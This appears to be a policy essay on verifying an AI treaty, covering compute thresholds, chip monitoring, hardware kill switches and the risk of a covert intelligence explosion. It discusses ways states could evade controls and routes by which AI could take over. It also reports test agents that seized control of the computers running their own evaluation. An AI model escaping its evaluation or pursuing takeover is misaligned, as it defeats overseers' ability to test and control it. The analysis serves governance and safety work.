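| Years after signature | FLOP for the same capability | Time on 1,000 hidden H100s | Unmonitored cluster that gives the same assurance |
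|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 16 H100e |
| 1 | 3.3×10²³ | 10 days | 5 H100e |
| 2 | 1.1×10²³ | 3 days | 2 H100e |
| 3 | 3.7×10²² | 1 day | less than 1 H100e |

After three years, a single chip would exceed the limit. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous too, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if governments could do it. A fixed limit would also become less effective, because after a little over two years a run just under 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ today.

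Progress is also uneven. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design that most modern language models use, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress. To allow for such surprises, the draft lets the head of the technical body lower the thresholds immediately when waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China agree to keep it. Each could be reluctant, since a lower threshold would bring more of its own industry under inspection.

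This is why the draft restricts research. If methods stopped improving, the first row of the table would continue to apply, and the rest of the system would have time to work. Scher and colleagues dislike the idea but see no alternative. The draft would ban or control work that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, allows training outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. It would not restrict work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis.

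Verifying such a ban is harder than counting chips, because research can take place on ordinary computers. The draft relies on the fact that few people could do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and say that many in the field think only a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They could also check the permitted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. These runs may use only approved methods, so a new technique in the code is evidence that somebody has broken the ban.

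This may slow down a large programme, but Scher and colleagues concede that a small one, with a few researchers and widely available hardware, might go undetected. Governments also could not undo the gain by responding. They can seize chips, but researchers would still know the better method, just as Iran's engineers still know how to build centrifuges. If the method leaked, every state's breakout time would shrink at once.

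### Who acts on the alarm

The draft is more specific about enforcement than most writing on AI treaties, so Iklé's complaint does not apply to it. If a state does not clear up a suspicion, the Council can order more monitoring, make the state give up its chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, states can take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on hardware. A state that carries one out must say publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

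The United States and China, the two states that matter most, can each block a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspicious site at short notice. Such a visit needs the consent of every Council member, and at first they are the only members. If Washington suspected a hidden data centre in China, Beijing could veto the visit, and it would also have a say over which inspectors came. To make up for this, the draft gives both governments all the technical body's information, which they can add to their own intelligence. It also lets any party take Protective Actions on credible evidence without the Council's permission. Between two nuclear powers, the treaty would then depend on whether one was willing to attack the other's data centres.

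Declared chips are also a risk, because a government could take them over. The draft acknowledges that leaving chips in place may make breakout too quick. If states dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. The draft instead keeps the chips and relies on monitoring, with an option to limit annual production so that stocks do not grow too large.

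Matching the Iran deal's year of warning would require a much stricter limit. If training a dangerous model took 10²⁷ FLOP, a country would need about 79,000 H100s to do it in a year. Guaranteeing a year's warning would therefore mean capping each country at roughly that number, which is fewer than some single data centres have. If a country had a million H100s, the warning would be about a month, and better training methods would shorten it further.

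A state that openly withdraws from the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice, compared with three in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and surrender or destroy its larger chip clusters before leaving. If it refused, the other parties would be in the same position as with any other breakout, but they would have no doubt about what was happening.

### Where the talks stand

No international agreement in force limits training compute or lets inspectors check how a state uses its AI chips. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty they propose does not exist. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but set up no way to check that either side complies.

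U.S.-China talks have since widened to include the incident channel and the dialogue that followed the September 2026 summit. Axios reported that the next exchange is due by November. Washington calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement, according to Reuters, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

On the path MIRI sketches towards its treaty, these talks belong to the early stages, when the two governments make joint declarations and open lines of communication. They would next give each other advance notice of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits and test ways of verifying chip use. Nuclear verification also developed in steps. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* points out that every one of the strongest nuclear systems grew out of a weaker one. It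 recommends starting with a limited system whose authority can expand without a new treaty. The Additional Protocol, by contrast, needed ratification country by country, and many states have still not accepted it more than 25 years after the IAEA approved it.

The verification equipment is not ready either. Most of the methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* need years of development, although one device that sits beside existing chips and checks their work might take less than two. Until then, the best substitute is to let inspectors into data centres to count the chips and watch the cables. With that access, they would need much less of the missing technology. If the two presidents signed the MIRI draft now, inspectors could start on that work at once. Where they could not tell what chips were doing, the draft would require the operator to turn those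 chips off.

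## Chips that block violations: the case for prevention

An order to turn off every chip that inspectors cannot interpret goes further than detection, because it stops the computing before anyone has proved a violation. Some researchers would design the chips themselves to prevent a forbidden training run from starting or finishing.

Advocates of prevention argue that if one forbidden model could let its owner override every rival, or could escape human control, inspectors would have to be almost certain of catching every attempt in time. Even early detection might not be enough, as the North Korean case showed. A chip that stops by itself does not depend on a council meeting or a government being willing to bomb a data centre. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect such chips to help "where conventional deterrence fails", against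 both terrorists who do not mind punishment and states strong enough to resist it.

Blocking should also cope better than detection with progress in training methods, which shortens forbidden runs and leaves inspectors less time to notice them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that a control on each chip does not weaken in this way. Such a control blocks short forbidden runs as well as long ones, as long as somebody updates the rules to cover them.

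### What each design would block

In the simplest design, a chip does a set amount of work, or runs for a set time, and then stops until an outside authority renews its licence. The operator can bring the new licence to computers with no internet connection on a physical medium. As a commercial precedent, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, cite Intel, which sells server processors with features that customers can activate after purchase through firmware, the low-level software that runs a device.

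A licence blocks nothing until it runs out, so its length matters. Suppose again that a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP and that a state has a million H100s, which could train it in 29 days. With a three-month licence, a state that had just renewed could finish three such runs before its chips stopped. With a one-week licence, it would get about a quarter of the way through the first. (The "continue" messages in a proposal called Plan A work on a similar principle.)

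Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would control what a chip does as well as how long it runs. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a small second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the data and instructions going in and out. To enforce a cap on training operations, each guarantee processor would attach a record of the operations used so far to every intermediate result it passes on. The records would add up to the total for the whole model, even one trained on thousands of chips, and the chips would stop when the total reached the cap. The processor could also certify that a model stayed below the cap without disclosing the exact total, which would ease the conflict between assurance and secrecy that Daley describes.

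The rules could be updated. Each guarantee processor would have to install a signed update at regular intervals, for example every three months, or its chip would stop working. Depending on the agreement, the chip's owner or a quorum of states could sign the updates. The original *flex HEGs memo* (2024) described periodic updates signed by several parties.

Al Ramiah and colleagues combine several such devices with chip tracking and export controls in a proposal called the Compute Pause Button. They compare blocking to payroll tax, which the government collects before employees see the money, and inspection to a tax audit. Besides licences and caps, the proposal includes "fixed sets", which limit how many chips can work together on one run, and "model locking", which encrypts a trained model so that it runs only on approved chips. Model locking would stop thieves and unauthorised releases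 but not misuse by the developer. Fixed sets may not be useful for long, because research at Google DeepMind has shown that developers can spread training across sites with about a hundredth of the connection speed previously needed.

Governments could also move chips to sites with inspectors and a single switch that cuts power to all the chips there. Koopmanschap and Barten see this as the most reliable fallback, because it works even if nobody can tell what the chips are doing. Of the eight proposals they compared, seven include on-site inspectors, four include kill switches and three include licences delivered through firmware, but only MIRI's draft treaty would gather chips into monitored sites. Under joint control, no single government would have the right to turn the power back on. But every site would be in some country's territory, and the host government could expel the inspectors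 and take over the switch. The other parties would know at once, but they would still have to respond, as they would to any detected violation.

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed that manufacturers stop making chips that can train frontier models and make "inference-only" chips instead, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. The plan would limit what chips can do instead of guarding them. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explain it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Some inference-only chips could have a single approved model built into the circuits. Members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that governments would phase out the older chips, though they might keep some in internationally governed "scientific preserves".

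The group thinks such a pause could last ten years or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, in ten years two chips could do what takes 100,000 today. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers need training chips to test new methods, but nobody knows by how much.

### Resisting tampering and revealing it

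All the other designs depend on the owner being unable to remove the device. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that somebody has opened it, like the seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material, but the chip inside still works. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attempt to open it and permanently disables the chip before anyone can use it without the controls.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done, because a state that wants to look compliant will not risk broken seals. Guaranteeing what a chip will do in the future requires an enclosure that responds to tampering, because a state that no longer minds getting caught can break every seal and start training.

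With tamper-evident hardware, if a state is prepared to cheat openly, a scheme meant to prevent violations can therefore only detect them. If the state with a million H100s breaks the seals just after a monthly inspection, its 29-day run will be finished when the inspectors return. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip could send a frequent "all OK" signal, and that inspectors would investigate any that stopped sending it. With a daily signal, the other governments would have about four weeks to decide and act, but stopping the run would still depend on them. If the enclosures were tamper-responsive and worked, breaking them would leave the state with a million dead chips. Even a test on 10,000 chips would cost it about $310 million at 2025 prices.

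Tamper resistance is a matter of degree. Manufacturers rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a burglar with tools, and an enclosure around a chip could have a similar rating. Petrie and Aarne believe that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. The effort required per chip matters more than whether a state could do it. If a skilled team needed one day per chip, 100 teams would need 100 days to defeat the enclosures on 10,000 chips, and other governments would have that long to detect the tampering.

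### Cost and readiness

Nobody knows what flexHEGs would cost at scale. Petrie and Aarne guess that data centre owners would normally tolerate an extra 1–2%, rising to 5% if regulators required it and 20% if their leaders were strongly in favour. Engineers could use these figures as targets, but may not be able to meet them. Once installed, the hardware would save money on inspectors. Software alone could in theory do some of the verification with cryptographic proofs, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calls these "egregiously expensive" for AI.

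Al Ramiah and colleagues collected estimates of how much more research each mechanism needs, mostly from the people who had proposed them:

| Mechanism | Research still needed in 2025 | Resistance to tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Licences through firmware | Within a year | Low |
| Fixed sets of chips | Less than a year | Medium |
| FlexHEGs, including caps on compute | Several years | High |
| Model locking | 1–5 years | High, with secure hardware |

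The mechanisms that are quickest to deploy are also the easiest to remove. Firmware licences could run on chips that states already own, but they rely on whatever security the manufacturer built in.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build flexHEGs into all the leading designs for new chips. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. They wanted the technology to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, but a manufacturer that began at the end of 2026 would finish this process between autumn 2030 and late 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but the devices would be easier to separate from the chips.

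The technology is still in the research and prototype stage. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the flexHEG reports, and a philanthropic call for proposals, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms*, offered money for related work. One flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures a chip's power use in detail, which helps to verify what the chip is doing but does not block anything. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a project led by Northrop Grumman to pair Nvidia chips with separate security hardware, which would check that the surroundings are safe before the chip handles sensitive data. The project is meant to protect American secrets, so a rival government would not have to trust it.

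Some sealed enclosures destroy the secrets inside them when opened. In 2025, four products held the top American security certification, but these protect small cryptographic processors. An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which its enclosure would have to let out without giving intruders a way in.

In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, still urged the US government to speed up the development of verification technology. Fithian told Nautilus in the autumn that the tools were still in development and would probably take some time to become solid. Detection is closer to ready because inspectors could start counting chips at once, but most other detection methods also need years of work.

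### The chips already sold

New hardware leaves existing chips unchanged. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, possibly millions, have no known owner.

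Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking new chips to be much easier than finding the ones already sold, as does *The Closing Window* (2026). New chips come from a few factories, which governments could inspect or, at worst, close, while old ones could be almost anywhere. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the controls on monitored ones do, yet the proposals they reviewed focus more on the monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also notes that controls on monitored chips cannot rule out research or training in a secret data centre.

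Waiting for old chips to become obsolete may not help either. Petrie and Aarne's displacement estimate is about frontier development, where older chips stop mattering because newer ones provide so much more computing. But 1,000 old H100s would still be enough to violate a limit as low as the one in MIRI's draft. A treaty that capped chip production would also slow the replacement of old chips.

### Who can switch it off

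A government that buys chips with a built-in stop needs to know who can trigger it. In *'Kill switch'*, a Business Standard column, Sharma writes that manufacturers can design chips to be disabled remotely, and that this has become a concern for national sovereignty. He adds that no major chipmaker has publicly admitted to disabling chips already in use because of an export-control violation.

American politicians have added to the worry with proposals for AI "kill switches". *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes these as emergency shutdowns that could cut off anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. It also reports that some of the proposals would let government officials order a shutdown. Unlike a chip that stops automatically at a limit, a kill switch works only if someone decides in time to use it. A foreign government that depends on American chips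 would also want to know whether such an order could shut down its chips.

FlexHEG designers have tried to answer this. The part that destroys a chip after tampering would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The design would be open source, and experts from each side could take apart a random sample of devices. Dalrymple, who originated the idea, requires in *flexHEG* (2025) that owners can trust the hardware and that it has no channel for covert surveillance. Petrie and colleagues would also require several major states to approve any change to the rules, and would irrevocably allow some kinds of work.

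But requiring regular updates also creates an off switch. If Washington and Beijing must both sign each update, either can shut down all the chips, including its own, by refusing to sign. The less a country relies on AI, the more useful this threat is to it. If updates need only a majority of states to sign, the majority can cut off the rest. The chips could keep running whenever the signatories disagree, but then a state that wanted to break the rules would only have to cause a disagreement. Inspection does not have this problem, because the chips keep running if the inspectors leave.

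Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing could be abused. They argue that flexHEGs set up only to verify would give governments no coercive power that they lack today. States would probably accept such chips more readily, but the chips would detect violations rather than block them. Inference-only chips would give a rival less leverage, provided they could keep running approved models without anyone's permission.

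### What a delay is worth

A flaw in a standard device could free every chip that contains it from control, whereas an inspector who misses a hidden site misses one violation. Petrie and colleagues therefore want inspections, whistleblower rewards and intelligence to back up the hardware. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10,000 and a penalty of 50, deterrence required a 99.5% chance of stopping the cheater, which is beyond any inspection system. If hardware blocked 95% of attempts and inspectors caught 95% of the rest in time, 99.75% would fail. This would be enough if a blocked attempt left the cheater as badly off as a detected one, and if the hardware and the inspectors failed independently, which they would not if inspectors got most of their information from the same guarantee processors.

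The flexHEG designers' own explanation of why an agreement would last also depends on detection. In their simple model, an agreement is stable if violations are detected early enough that a cheater has at most a 75% chance of winning the race. They also assume that the parties see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without an agreement, and value winning at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If the balance is worth 1, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, a cheater's expected payoff at these limits is 0.75 × 1.5 × 0.9, or about 1.01. Cheating is then worth roughly as much as complying, and slower detection would make it worth more.

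Blocking helps most by slowing cheating down. Suppose it stopped the state with a million H100s from using its declared chips for the 29-day run, but the state had secretly kept 45,000 others (1% of the 4.5 million that Epoch could not trace to a known company). The run would then take about 21 months. If governments needed six months to notice the violation and respond, they would be far too late to stop the 29-day run, but could stop the slower one about 15 months before it finished.

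A state without a hidden stock of chips would have to make new ones, which would take longer still. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments could lock down the supply chain by controlling one company that makes an essential part, such as ASML. Moving one of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Mint. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that a chip-making state could still leave the agreement by producing chips without the devices. They say it could do so only gradually, so the others would have time to react.

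The hardware would also make violations easier to prove, because a state would find it much harder to explain away a thousand opened chip enclosures than a discrepancy in a plutonium plant's accounts.

But the delay would not last if training methods kept improving. With training efficiency tripling each year, the run on 45,000 hidden chips would take seven months if it began one year after the treaty was signed, and just over two months if it began two years after. If a response still took six months, blocking the declared chips would protect the treaty for little more than a year, unless governments used that time to find the hidden ones.

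## A secret intelligence explosion: could cheating pay off within weeks?

Human researchers, with growing help from AI, produce the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency. A hidden project might progress much faster if AI systems did its research, since each improvement would also produce better researchers. The rapid acceleration that could result is called an intelligence explosion. It is the most serious objection to relying on timely detection, because a violation that succeeded within weeks would leave inspectors and diplomats too little time to act.

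Suppose again that a state has 45,000 hidden H100s, which would need 21 months to train a dangerous model of 10²⁷ FLOP. Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding the chips first, so the state does not start the run. Instead, it uses the chips to run copies of the best model it already has, which look for ways to train a better one with less computing. After a few months, the copies have halved the computing that the dangerous model requires. The state uses the new method to train a somewhat better model, which is also a better researcher than the last. By the time inspectors have found the site and governments have agreed on a response, the forbidden run might take only weeks.

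AI workers also make a project easier to hide. They do not resign or defect, and their operators can read everything they write and erase their memories. A few dozen people could direct thousands of them, leaving few potential whistleblowers, whom the MIRI draft relies on. From outside, a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one serving customers. But the project would still need chips and power, and a developer that hid its best models would give up the revenue that pays for more chips.

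### How the loop works

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop with two steps. People and AI systems find better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Better algorithms and computing power together produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements. The paper examines whether this loop could keep speeding up without more people or chips, which it calls a self-sustaining acceleration.

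Ideas tend to become harder to find, which works against the loop. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more researchers. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort.

Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency roughly doubles the research that the same chips can do. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last one, but research also goes twice as fast, so the doubling takes just as long. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research and 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research and twice as long.

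These differences build up quickly. Suppose the first doubling takes two months. With r at 0.5, the second takes four months and the third takes eight, so progress keeps slowing. With r at 2, the second takes six weeks, the third takes one month and the fifth takes two weeks. The infinite series would add up to less than seven months. Software would reach physical limits long before completing the series, but nobody knows how much it could improve first.

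One way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips about 3.3-fold. If research effort has tripled each year, then threefold yearly growth in efficiency gives an r of 1. The highest estimate of efficiency growth they list, tenfold a year for all training methods together, gives about 2.1, while another, 2.5-fold a year for the first phase of training at the largest scale, gives about 0.8. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of the line between an explosion and a fizzle.

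### How fast and how far

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has tried to estimate how likely this is. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that once AI systems have fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

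How far software could improve is the weakest part of the estimate. Its basis is largely interviews, in which people guessed how much more efficient than the human brain an AI system could become. In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors accepted a reader's point that the range was much too narrow, and that a wider one would put more probability on really dramatic explosions. (It would presumably also put more on small ones.)

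Other forecasts are similar. According to a summary of the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expects four to five years of progress in one year after full automation, which he thinks could come in 2030 or 2031.

All these figures concern the software loop, in which AI improves AI software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this loop from two others, in which AI designs better chips or builds more of them. A cheater would find those much harder to hide because they need chip factories and chipmaking machines, while a software loop can run on chips the state already has.

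### Why experiments might slow it down

The main counterargument is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need computing. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The rest went to training that did not directly produce a public model. A million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

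Suppose research output depends equally on the number of AI researchers and on computing for experiments. Doubling only the researchers then raises output by a factor of 1.4. If r is 2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research, so it takes as long as the last one and progress doesn't accelerate. If r is 1, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last.

The limit would be even stricter if researchers could not substitute for experiments at all. If a project spends half its time thinking and half running experiments, infinitely fast thinking only doubles its pace. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about algorithms. When training has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computation can fall by half at most. They expect this to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI can improve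 the other stage too.

These limits would constrain a covert project more than an open one. A company that runs short of computing power can buy more chips, but a hidden project that does so risks exposure. Any chips it uses to run AI researchers are unavailable for experiments. Some improvements may also be worth less at small scale. One study the paper cites found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

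The counterargument would be weaker if AI systems doing research chose their experiments better than people do, or learned more from small ones. Better algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, although this helps less if experiments must grow with the models they are meant to improve. Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, using changes in their relative price, but the results were inconclusive.

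### What 2026 has shown

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who had led what. At that point the company had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

That same month, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop was. They measured capabilities with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers who use AI suggested a gain of about 9%, roughly 60% of what the loop needed. The paper describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, because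 the gain per point has been rising.

Newer evidence came on 5 November from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and also employs Cunningham. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing Anthropic staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Their best guess, with wide uncertainty, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

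Anthropic's benchmark index gave a factor of 1.9. The company's documentation for a recent model gave 1.7, and the figure rose because METR included unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself without people) less than a year away. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

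Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR itself was more cautious, saying the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Staff estimates are much higher, with employees who used the best internal model saying it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size and question framing.

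Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research, but noted METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

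The September and November findings are compatible, since Anthropic can double its pace while its staff and stock of chips keep growing, even if the loop would fade without that growth. The weaker result matters more for a treaty, because a covert project would have only the chips it had hidden. But METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the study.

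Progress can also speed up for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that, after a one-off jump, models trained to reason at length before answering improved two to three times as fast as others on three measures, with no acceleration on a fourth. In 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* observed that recent gains had come largely without larger training runs. This is a problem for a treaty that monitors the size of training runs, whether people or AI systems find the new methods.

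METR's study also suggests that inspectors would struggle to detect an intelligence explosion directly. METR had a company's cooperation and 11 weeks, and still could not tell whether progress had sped up by a third or tripled. Treaty inspectors at an unfriendly laboratory would probably learn even less. It would be more useful for them to look for undeclared chips than to try to measure how fast the models on those chips were improving.

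### Christiano's case for urgency

A few days after METR published its findings, Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, in Toronto. He helped invent a training technique behind modern chatbots, later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He mainly worries that AI systems will seize power for themselves. He does not discuss a state cheating on a treaty, but the same speed would matter in both cases.

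Christiano compared AI research with mathematics, where he thinks AI achieved more in October 2026 than the field had in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledged that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing, but pointed out that it attracts far more investment. He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. In a year, the share that AI systems did acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40%.

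Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, while warning that his data deserved little confidence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a summary by Mowshowitz, reports that he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, and thought ten years of AI progress in one year was possible. These are personal judgements that have changed quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, and by November he thought it was closer to 10% than to 1%.

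The mathematics comparison may mislead in one respect, because a mathematician can check a proof without running a large experiment. October's results show what happens when computing power is only a weak constraint, so they are less informative about a project with 45,000 chips and a long queue of experiments.

Christiano's concern about theft bears more directly on treaties. He doubts that AI companies could protect a very powerful model from a determined state. A cheater that stole such a model could skip most of its own research, much as a country that acquired 60% enriched uranium could skip most of the enrichment work. If a pause left dangerous models in storage, its parties would therefore have to guard them as carefully as they counted chips.

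### Turning a lead into power

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state with the best AI in the world must still turn its lead into cyberattacks, weapons or industrial strength that its rivals cannot resist. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union.

One reason to expect a delay is that AI speeds up physical work less than thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the largest gains in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. New weapons need materials, tests and factories, and satellites can see many of these. If a covert project began to build drone swarms, other governments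 would have a second chance to notice it.

AI might also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the "broad" ones that matter in the wider economy. A feedback loop could improve the first much faster than the second. The hidden project would then have AIs that were excellent at AI research but mediocre at designing weapons.

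Rivals would also keep their nuclear forces. To attack a nuclear power without fear of retaliation, the cheater would have to find its submarines, disable its missiles or corrupt the systems that transmit launch orders. It would need to succeed almost completely, since one surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads. It also could not rehearse against the real systems without risking exposure. Better AI might eventually make this possible, but locating submarines requires sensors in the ocean as well as software.

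However, some routes to power need little construction. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Patel interviews a researcher who describes how AI systems might take over by attacking infrastructure through computer networks, threatening to release biological weapons, building robot armies, and offering technology to countries that cooperate. A government in command of such systems could use the same methods, and only the robot armies would require much industry. Christiano's own list includes hacking, persuasion, drones and new weapons. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the company Hugging Face and gained control of the computers that ran their own evaluation. They did this without building any factories, though they were not trying to overthrow anyone.

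Nuclear weapons also protect a country against only some kinds of defeat. They deter invasion, and a government might threaten to use them if its electricity grid were about to fail. It would hardly start a nuclear war because a rival had better software or an economy growing several times faster than its own. A patient cheater could therefore get far ahead without doing anything that would make a nuclear threat believable.

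Physical projects might also speed up more than governments can. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall about three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision forced within 24 hours "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks". If a cheater's technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, it would make twenty months' worth of progress during two months of talks.

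Nuclear forces make a complete victory within weeks unlikely, because the cheater would need nearly flawless attacks on systems that their owners have spent decades protecting. Nuclear forces do much less to prevent a gain that other states could not reverse. The cheater would have that gain once it had finished the model and copied it to enough places, even if exploiting it took years.

### How long cheating would take to pay off

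The table shows how long the hidden project described above would take to produce a finished model if all 45,000 chips first worked on better methods and then switched to training at the best moment. It also shows how much of that time would remain for detection if governments needed three months to decide and act.

| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (r) | First doubling takes two months | First doubling takes two weeks |
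|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 months, 8 left for detection | 6 months, 3 left |
| 1 | 9 months, 6 left | 3 months, almost none left |
| 2 | 6 months, 3 left | under 2 months, none left |

Without any improvement in methods, the run would take 21 months. Even a fairly strong software explosion leaves some time in the left-hand column, because the first doublings are slow and the chips still have to finish a large run. An inspection system that detects the project within three months would be just fast enough in every row of that column, but in the right-hand column only if r were 0.5.

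On present evidence, the left-hand column is more likely. Cunningham and colleagues collect rates of efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold a year, which means a doubling every four to eight months. A first doubling in two weeks would be at least seven times as fast. Anthropic has roughly doubled its overall pace, but with far more people than a hidden project could employ. The September estimate of the loop's strength, about 60% of what it needs, is closest to the top row. But these figures describe the AI of late 2026. A state that began cheating two years later would start with better AI systems to do its research, possibly stolen ones, and each month of ordinary progress would move its position closer to the right-hand column.

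Every entry would be shorter if the dangerous run were smaller or the hidden stock of chips were larger. The 45,000 chips would finish a 10²⁵ FLOP run in only about a week, even without an intelligence explosion.

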